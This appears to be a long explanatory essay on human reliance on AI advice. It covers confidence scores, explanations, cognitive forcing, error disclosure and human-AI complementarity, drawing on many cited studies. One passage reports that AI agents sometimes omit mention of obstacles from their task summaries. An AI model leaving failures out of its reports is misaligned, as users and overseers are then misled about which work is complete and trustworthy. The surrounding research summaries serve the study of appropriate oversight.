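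The researchers conclude that either the AI or a radiologist should decide most cases alone, unless training can correct these mistakes. They worked out the best way to divide cases of possible airspace opacity, a clouded area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly all cases. If a missed case costs far more, radiologists should handle about half, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, because they did better than the AI where it was uncertain. Ideal reasoners would do better with the AI's help, and would use it in 79% of cases if a missed case cost $10,000.

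Dividing the cases this way could change how radiologists behave, since a radiologist who receives a case would know that the AI had found it difficult. The result also comes from one image classifier, and 48% of the radiologists improved with it. Most published comparisons are more favourable. In their review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that people with AI did better than people alone in 76 of 87 comparisons. They warn against reading this as an estimate of the average benefit, because the studies measured very different outcomes.

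### When the label changes the correction

The radiologists knew that an AI had made the predictions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have treated a colleague's estimates differently. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this kind of difference by changing only the label. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was.

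When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a colleague's, the opposite of what simple aversion to algorithms would predict. Their own marks were off by an average of 1.58 points with the AI label and 1.38 with the colleague label. Adjusting for differences between the teachers put the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out a similar effect, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

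The reason is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how able teachers thought the AI was, and suggest that harshness makes a marker look competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, and gave these ratings only after choosing their own marks.

The suggested mark itself may also have mattered more than its label. Even when the three-point error supposedly came from a colleague and the correct answers were on the page, teachers' marks kept almost half of the error in the harsh version and nearly two-thirds in the lenient one. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may reflect teachers' own ideas of a fair mark.

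### Too much and too little in one session

A person who treats all of a machine's advice alike can rely on it too little and too much within the same hour. The secretary who expected her transcription program to be equally accurate in every room wasted time checking the quiet recordings and let errors through in the noisy ones.

People's confidence is only a partial guide to when they should defer to a machine. The AI helped the radiologists when they were initially unsure, but it made their judgments worse when they were initially confident that a condition was absent. They would have done better to ignore it in many of those cases, even though they gave it too little weight overall.

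When the machine is more accurate than the person, rejecting its answers indiscriminately lowers accuracy. Suppose a person gets 75% of yes-or-no questions right and a machine gets 90%, and their errors are independent. In 200 questions they disagree on 60, and the machine is right on 45 of these. If the person overrides it in 20 of the disagreements at random, she loses about 15 right answers and gains about 5. To gain more than she loses, she must be right in more than half of the cases she overrides, but she is right in only a quarter of all the disagreements.

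Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A dissertation also called *Algorithm Aversion* reports that people may be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. However, people can also discard good advice when they make these adjustments.

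The losses are also easy to overlook. A manager who overrides a sales forecast learns how much she sold, but she won't know whether the forecast was closer than her own figure unless she saved it. If she recorded each override with the machine's answer and the outcome, she could count how often she was right to intervene.

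## Designs meant to improve reliance

Designers have tried to improve reliance by displaying a machine's confidence, explaining its answers, warning users about its weaknesses or making them think before they accept its advice. Any of these could change how much advice people accept without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a user accepts 80% of a program's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and a warning lowers these figures to 60% and 30%. She follows fewer wrong answers, but the gap between the two figures is still 30 percentage points. If the program is right 80 times in 100, the warning leads her to reject 16 more right answers and only 4 more wrong ones. The warning would be worth having only if the program were usually wrong. A design that widens the gap helps her tell right answers from wrong ones.

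### Stated confidence

A confidence score is meant to help users decide which answers to check. The score is calibrated if about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The table shows two imaginary apps that identify plants, each with 100 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Right answers, calibrated app | Right answers, overconfident app |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 45 |
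| 80% | 80 | 60 |
| 95% | 95 | 75 |

The second app overstates its accuracy by 15, 20 and 20 percentage points at its three confidence levels. Its expected calibration error, the average of these gaps weighted by the number of answers at each level, is about 18 points. Even the calibrated app gets five of its 95%-confidence answers wrong, so one confident mistake doesn't show that an app is miscalibrated.

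In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI's stated confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a supposed AI's advice, stated with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles. The confidence matched the advice's accuracy on eight puzzles (high when it was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

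The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence matched its correctness, but by only 2 when the confidence was reversed. People who started with a wrong answer usually switched to correct advice if its confidence was high, but usually kept their answer if its confidence was low.

Fregosi and colleagues describe this experiment as a comparison of well-calibrated and miscalibrated scores, but everyone saw both kinds in the same session. Over the whole session, the high and low labels matched whether the answer was right or wrong on only 8 of 15 puzzles, so they were almost useless, yet people followed them. The experiment shows that people act on stated confidence, which helps them only to the extent that the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. People can learn to reinterpret a distorted score if they get enough feedback, as Li and Steyvers found,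 but few users get that much.

Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) attributes this to people being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. If even a machine's least confident answers are more reliable than the user's own, a low score is no reason to override it.

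Overstating an AI's confidence can sometimes improve people's decisions, according to work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that Fregosi and colleagues discuss. This makes sense if people give good advice too little weight, as the radiologists did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. But an inflated confidence score would mislead anyone who needs the actual probability, such as the forager deciding whether to eat a mushroom.

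A chatbot can also mark individual words as uncertain. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which such marks reduced over-reliance, often while slowing people down, but didn't reliably improve appropriate reliance. The marks seem mostly to have made people accept less of what the chatbot said.

### Explanations

An explanation might expose a flaw in a machine's reasoning, or it might just make the answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this on beer and book reviews, which people had to classify as positive or negative, and on questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights of the words that supported the answer.

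Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, people scored 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when highlights were added. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, though, the explanation helped people even when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to spot, and the researchers suggest that people learned from these mistakes to rely on the AI less.

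The researchers also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Doubting the AI could help them only if they also found the right answer themselves.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they make an answer easier to check. Highlights show which words influenced a program, but not whether its answer is right. When a program picks the exit from a maze, a drawn path does make its answer easier to check. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can quickly trace a drawn path, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. If the path crosses a wall, the answer may still be right, because another route could lead to the same exit.

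Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier research. They judged that the explanation allowed people to check the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 comparisons, but in those three, people working with the AI also did better than either alone when they had no explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public.

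Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea with mazes. People chose one of four exits with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, highlighting the path to the suggested exit made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions and more accurate overall. Highlighting made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") didn't help either, presumably because following it took so much effort.

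Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by arguing that people check an answer when the benefit seems worth the effort. In another of their experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version.

Whenever the AI was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. Most explanations don't expose errors this reliably. A language model, for example, can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and finding the flaw may be harder than working out the answer.

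Palod and colleagues tested explanations of this kind. They gave high school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Few participants could solve the problems themselves. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (percentage points) |
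|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was wider with every kind of explanation than with none. The full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did, without raising acceptance of wrong answers. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so a 14-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment is too small to rank the formats, and even the advantage of explanations over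 answers alone is uncertain.

Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not. Most of the answers whose reasoning they did not find helpful were wrong. A confusing explanation can therefore be a useful warning, and a more polished explanation might remove that warning.

Specialists are better able to check an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

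Part of this advantage came from better advice, since the step-by-step diagnoses were right in 80% of cases and the plain ones in 75%. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared in a comparison limited to cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help radiologists reject mistakes. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the plain format.

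A third format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Radiologists followed its first suggestion in 80% of the cases where both that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Listing alternatives is not the same as arguing against the first answer, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of other possibilities. The cases with wrong diagnoses differed between formats, which may explain some of the difference in results.

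Sources may help more than reasoning, because people can check a claim against them. *PaperTrail* describes research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while checkable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. In a fact-checking study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. Both findings fit Fok and Weld's argument.

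### Making people think first

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people judge before they see the advice, as in the heart-sound experiment, and for designs that delay the advice or require people to answer questions about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in three out of four meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait or ask for it.

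| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on the meals the AI got wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so we can estimate that when it was right, people found the ingredient in about 72% of meals with immediate advice and 67% with cognitive forcing. The loss per meal was much smaller than the gain per misleading meal, which suggests that people became somewhat better at judging the advice and not just less willing to take it. But they still did far worse on the misleading meals than people who had no AI.

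When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped people find the ingredient to replace about equally whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only those who enjoyed such thinking improved significantly.

Later results are mixed. The physicians who classified heart sounds gained nothing from judging first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

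A forced judgement helps only if the person's judgement is useful and she keeps to it when she is right. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working alone were right about half the time, so many of those who followed the AI gave up a correct answer. The physicians also had useful judgements but often abandoned them. The measured benefit also depends on the comparison group. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared cognitive forcing with advice that people followed very readily, which left plenty of room for improvement.

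The kind of question people are asked may also affect their reliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before deciding whether its draft was ready. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would differ if a step changed, and some had to do both. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work more demanding. Asking both kinds of question was no improvement. But people thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

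### Disclosing limits

A warning about a machine's weaknesses should help most when users can recognise the cases it applies to. Users who are warned that an app often misreads blurred photographs know what to check. A general warning that the app can make mistakes only gives them a reason to doubt everything equally.

Ventura and colleagues tested five introductions to their program for assessing skin lesions. The first group saw no examples of its output, the second saw a confident example, the third saw an unconfident one, and the fourth saw both. The fifth group also saw both, and learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could change the output a great deal.

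Only this last introduction had a reliable effect, which appeared in people's ratings of individual assessments but not in a general trust questionnaire. Compared with seeing no examples, it changed how closely people's trust matched the program's performance on three of the six performance measures. The confident and unconfident examples made no detectable difference.

The effect was also small. Which introduction people got explained about 3% of the variation in how far their trust was from the program's performance, while the set of lesions they saw explained about 31%. The analysis compared people's trust with the program's overall performance, so it doesn't show whether the warning made them trust wrong assessments less than right ones. The study didn't measure reliance.

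### Nudges

A nudge steers people's behaviour without removing any of their options. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 physicians who had received AI training. As in an earlier trial by Qazi's team, the physicians assessed six fictional patients and could consult a chatbot's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had inserted. Half the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings came from three other language models.

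Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This score combines all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the physicians rejected more wrong advice, accepted more right advice or both. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed recommendations, it would have averaged about 15 points on each. The trial also can't show which cues helped.

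Besides attracting attention, the traffic light gave physicians three more opinions on each case. It may work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. The researchers had inserted the mistakes into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If a misleading case caused ChatGPT to misdiagnose a patient, the other models might make the same mistake. The light would then be green, and a physician who had learned to rely on it might check less than she would have without it.

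### Practice with known errors

Pilots rehearse autopilot failures in simulators. At some airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and immediately tells the screener whether she found them. Employers could plant errors in the output of other machines in the same way.

Planting errors gives people practice at catching them, which they rarely get when the machine is accurate. Suppose an insurance clerk reviews 500 decisions a week by a program that is wrong 1% of the time. She will see about five errors, and may never hear about the ones she misses. If her employer adds 20 decisions with known errors and gives her prompt feedback, she has five times as many errors to practice on. The employer can also estimate her detection rate. If she catches 14 of the 20, it is about 70%, although a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 85%.

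The planted cases raise the share of wrong decisions she sees from 1% to almost 5%. If she still expects that many errors after the practice ends, she will reject too much good work. She may also get better at finding only the kinds of error her employer thought of. Someone also has to remove the planted decisions before they reach a customer.

Some experiments suggest that feedback can improve reliance. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though ordinary practice may have contributed. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people didn't learn from feedback where the assistant would fail, so the planted errors probably need a pattern that people can recognise.

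Practice also doesn't make checking easier. Everyone in the maze experiments had practised with the AI and learned immediately which of its suggestions were wrong. They still accepted wrong suggestions, especially in the harder mazes, where checking took more work. People who already know that a machine can fail may need an easier way to check it more than another reminder.

### After an error

An apology, an explanation or a visible correction may restore trust after a machine makes a mistake. Whether trust should recover depends on what has changed. Suppose a program that suggests drug doses gets one prescription in 100 wrong because it confuses two units. If its maker only apologises, the program is as dangerous as before. If the maker explains that the fault affects only children's doses, a pharmacist can check those and go on trusting the rest. If the maker fixes the fault and tests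 confirm the repair, the pharmacist has reason to trust the program with children's doses too.

Repairing trust in a program without reducing the risk would be a mistake, and a more persuasive apology would do more harm. Repairing trust would also be a mistake if people had trusted the program too much to begin with. Studies that count any recovery of trust as a success don't separate these cases from those where trust should recover.

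*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines whom people trust after a machine corrects a person. In the study, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course choice, then either found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. All participants ended up with a valid timetable.

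People trusted the adviser less after an oversight and were less willing to use that adviser again. This loss of trust was smallest when the AI checked automatically, but the AI's involvement made no significant difference, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. People also did not trust the AI more when it caught the mistake than when the adviser made no mistake.

It was reasonable to trust the adviser less, because the AI's correction didn't make the adviser more careful. But a student who will always have both the adviser and the AI should care about the mistakes that both miss. If the adviser overlooks a problem in one plan out of ten and the AI catches nine out of ten of those problems, only one plan in 100 has a problem that both miss. The participants had little evidence for estimating these rates, since each saw only one plan and the AI never made a mistake.

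Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts, even slightly, can make them more willing to use it. It doesn't make them better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes. Limiting the adjustments reduces the harm they can do. If a shop manager can change a sales forecast by at most five umbrellas, she can add at most five to its error. But the limit also prevents her from correcting large errors, such as a forecast of 200 umbrellas for a week when the shop will be closed.

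### Machines that report their own failures

Users would have fewer problems to find themselves if machines reported their own failures. For example, an AI agent that can't open a spreadsheet could say so in its summary instead of just leaving the figures out of its analysis. Unlike a general warning, such a report shows users which part of the work needs attention.

Agents don't always provide these reports. In November 2026, OpenAI found that its new models failed to mention obstacles to their work more often in two of its tests, and that added instructions reduced the omissions.

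A missing report is more misleading when users have come to expect one. Suppose an obstacle spoils ten tasks in every 100. If an agent reports nine of the ten, one of the 91 tasks it presents as complete is spoiled, or about 1%. If it reports only five, five of 95 are spoiled, or more than 5%. A user can't tell these agents apart from their summaries, but she could hide a file that a task requires and see whether each agent reports that it's missing.

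## Combining judgements that fail in different places

A person and a machine achieve complementarity when they do better together than either would alone, but a team can do better than the unaided person without meeting this standard. In an experiment by Cabrera and others, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with a program's help. The program alone scored 73%, so the team did better than the people alone but worse than the program. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation". This is a reasonable goal when the law or safety requires a person to decide. If only accuracy mattered, leaving the reviews to the program would have been better.

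### What a combination needs

Complementarity requires the person and the machine to make errors on different cases. Suppose a person and a program each get 80 of 100 questions right. If both get the same 20 wrong, choosing between their answers can't give a score above 80. If they get entirely different questions wrong, at least one of them is right on every question, so someone who always chose the correct answer from the two would score 100.

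It also requires a way to know whose answer to use. In the second case the person and the program disagree on 40 questions. Someone who chooses between them by coin toss picks the right answer on about 20 of these, and so ends up with about 80 right answers again.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, turn these requirements into two quantities. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of cases where the person is right and the machine is wrong. The risk, R, is the share where the person is wrong and the machine is right. Then

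accuracy of a perfect chooser = machine's accuracy + Ω

gain over the better of the two = the smaller of Ω and R

A real rule for choosing between the person and the machine, called a router, sends some cases to the person and the rest to the machine. It does better than the machine alone only if it sends the person more cases from Ω than from R.

### The record up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

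The average combines opposite results that depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. The AI was better in the hotel review experiment. Cabrera and others used the same design for classifying images of birds, where people were better, scoring 81% alone compared with 73% for the AI, and the two together scored 90%.

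Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. Luck may also explain part of the difference. If people's errors were independent of the program's, someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have gained about 15 percentage points on the reviews and 14 on the birds, so the potential gain looks similar. But people were right on only 55% of the reviews, which is barely better than guessing between two answers, and random guesses would be right on half of the program's mistakes. Most of the potential gain on the reviews would then come from lucky guesses, which nobody could identify without already knowing the answers.

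Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, since only 34 results came from creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

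A later reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that explanations were associated with gains when people also learned the correct answers, and with losses when they didn't. This finding is tentative because the experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Some later combinations have clearly succeeded. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model managed stock, starting from a conventional algorithm's recommendations. People who also saw the language model's suggestions scored about 10% higher than people without the language model or the language model without people, whichever did better. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more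 than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were the most accurate, because people and models made systematically different errors that partly cancelled out.

The experiments before mid-2023 used much weaker AI than people use now. As AI improves, it outperforms people working alone on more tasks. On such tasks in the experiments, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone.

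### People who catch what the AI misses

Shi and colleagues looked for complementarity in tasks relevant to AI safety, where people check the work of AI systems. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. In one dataset, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, and in another, whether an AI's message was deceptive. Three people judged each item without help, three with one kind of assistance, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

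The table compares unaided people with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a share of all items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Here Ω is 12.7% and R is 15.5%. Sonnet alone scores 65.3%, so a perfect chooser would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. For a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, Ω is 13.2% and a perfect chooser would score 76.6%.

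People's errors still overlapped a good deal with Sonnet's. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. But the two AI models' errors overlapped even more with each other. On seven of the eight datasets, unaided people were right on more of the items Sonnet got wrong than Gemini was, although they were less accurate overall than either model. So the most accurate partner available is not always the best one for a machine.

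On one group of household tasks, people were simply more cautious than Sonnet. They correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted. Among the safe tasks, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. Making Sonnet refuse more readily might therefore give some of the benefit of human judgement without involving people.

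The opportunity of 12.7% doesn't show how often people can correct AI in general, because the researchers chose datasets on which their screening model scored below 70% and dropped others on which AI was already close to perfect. Several datasets also offer only two answers, so some of the human corrections must be lucky guesses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found a smaller opportunity, with people right and the model GPT-5-mini wrong on 8.9% of items.

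### How assistance removed the corrections

Shi and colleagues then compared these unaided judgements with assisted ones. In the first kind of assistance, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each. The raters saw them in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that they wouldn't just take the first. In the second kind, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

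| Assistance | People's accuracy, all items | People's accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Proposed answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly moved because two changes almost cancelled out. Assisted people did better on the items the AI got right, by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. They did much worse on the items it got wrong, which are the only ones where a human check can add anything. With Sonnet's help, Ω fell from 12.7% to about 7%, and the highest accuracy a perfect chooser could reach fell from 78% to about 72%. The raters' average accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

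Offering several answers did little to make people consider the alternatives. On the deception dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer Sonnet had ranked first. The subtasks often left people nothing to do; on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of them itself.

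In one case, raters compared two replies to a question about harmful effects of music. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The user and all three unaided raters preferred this reply. Gemini, which couldn't see the earlier conversation, assumed the mention of a film was irrelevant or made up, and all three raters who had its help chose the other reply.

The researchers caution that these comparisons are observational. They collected the three conditions in separate studies on a recruitment platform, and their records don't show random assignment, so the people who worked with assistance may have differed from those who worked without it. A strict rule about answer formats also initially discarded a quarter of the unaided answers to the cultural questions but almost none of the answers given with subtasks, which produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that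 dataset. The researchers found and fixed this problem.

I would still be surprised if assistance had no part in a fall of 14 to 16 points.

 

Both kinds of assistance produced a similar drop in accuracy. This fits the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which people with access to a mistaken AI gave fewer right answers than people without it. Xu and colleagues did not see such a drop. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on the items where the model was least confident, and people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Nearly all of the significant improvement came on items where the model's suggestions were right, and accuracy did not change significantly where the suggestions were wrong.

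Showing people an AI's evidence without its verdict may preserve more of their own judgement. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion.

### Routers that could not find the opportunity

Another approach is to collect the human and AI answers separately and use a routing rule to choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of rule. One picked the more confident source, one picked the person whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and one used both confidence scores to predict how likely each source was to be right. They tested these in 260 configurations that varied the dataset, the measure of confidence, its calibration and the pairing of people and model.

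On average, the routers scored 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Even that average overstates their performance, because for each configuration the researchers counted whichever rule did best on the test items. Across all the test items pooled together, a simple rule scored slightly higher than Sonnet alone, 67.9% against 67.0%. The rule followed either the three raters or five answers from Sonnet, depending on which group agreed more among themselves. Choosing perfectly between them would have scored 79.1%. Xu and colleagues had found a similarly small gain, from 68.9% to 69.3%.

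The routers failed mainly because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, its stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For agreement among the human raters, the figure is 64%. Calibrating the scores doesn't solve this. If answers given 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, calibration changes their score to 70% but doesn't show which of them are wrong.

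Some of the most useful human corrections were to answers the AI gave with no sign of doubt. In 39 cases involving unsafe household tasks, people judged correctly but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The router kept Sonnet's answer in all 39.

### Why calibrated trust is not enough

Suppose a translator works with a program, and both mistranslate the same 20 idioms out of 100. She knows exactly which of the program's translations are wrong, so she accepts the 80 good ones and replaces the other 20 with her own, which are wrong too. Although she relies on the program exactly when she should, the team scores 80, the same as either alone, because she can't correct its mistakes.

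*Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested three designs meant to calibrate people's trust in an AI. The human-AI teams did better than either people or the AI alone, but only by about 3–4%, partly because there were few cases that only one of the two could handle.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, estimated how much calibrating people's trust in AI would improve their accuracy. They used data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. People gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. According to the researchers' model, correcting this would raise accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and almost not at all with Llama. Even the improvement with GPT-4o would only bring the team closer to the accuracy GPT-4o achieved alone.

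More trust can also do harm when people double-count evidence they share with the machine, as the radiologists did. In the model by Kong and colleagues, giving the AI too little weight partly offsets this mistake, and a more capable AI can make such people less accurate by giving them more evidence to double-count.

Combining a person's judgements with a program's isn't guaranteed to help, even if they make different errors and both have calibrated confidence. Suppose a person and a program judge whether 100 paintings are genuine.

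| Paintings | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Right, 80% sure | Right, 80% sure |
| 15 | Right, 60% sure | Wrong, 80% sure |
| 15 | Wrong, 80% sure | Right, 60% sure |
| 10 | Wrong, 60% sure | Wrong, 60% sure |

Both are perfectly calibrated. Each is right on 60 of the 75 paintings where it is 80% sure and on 15 of the 25 where it is 60% sure, so each scores 75 alone. Following whichever is more confident, the obvious rule, gives the wrong answer in all 30 disagreements, and the team scores 60. Following the less confident one would give 90. Neither one's own record shows which rule is better, so choosing between them requires knowing what happens when the two disagree.

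Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situation, do worse than the least accurate source. The only rules that avoid this are those that in effect always follow the same source. Such a rule can still defer to another source when that source is completely certain, because a calibrated source is never wrong when it is certain. One could therefore let the program decide and have a person overrule it only when the mistake is obvious.

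Combining judgements can still succeed in practice, although the theorem rules out a guarantee. Peng and colleagues explain that combinations can work reliably when the sources' errors are independent, or when someone has learned from past cases how those errors are related.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer uses such past cases to train a machine to hand over the decisions that a person would handle better. The system has two parts, a classifier that proposes an answer and a "rejector" that decides who answers. The training data include the person's answers as well as the correct ones. The best policy is to hand over a case when

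probability that the person is right on this case ≥ probability that the classifier's best answer is right

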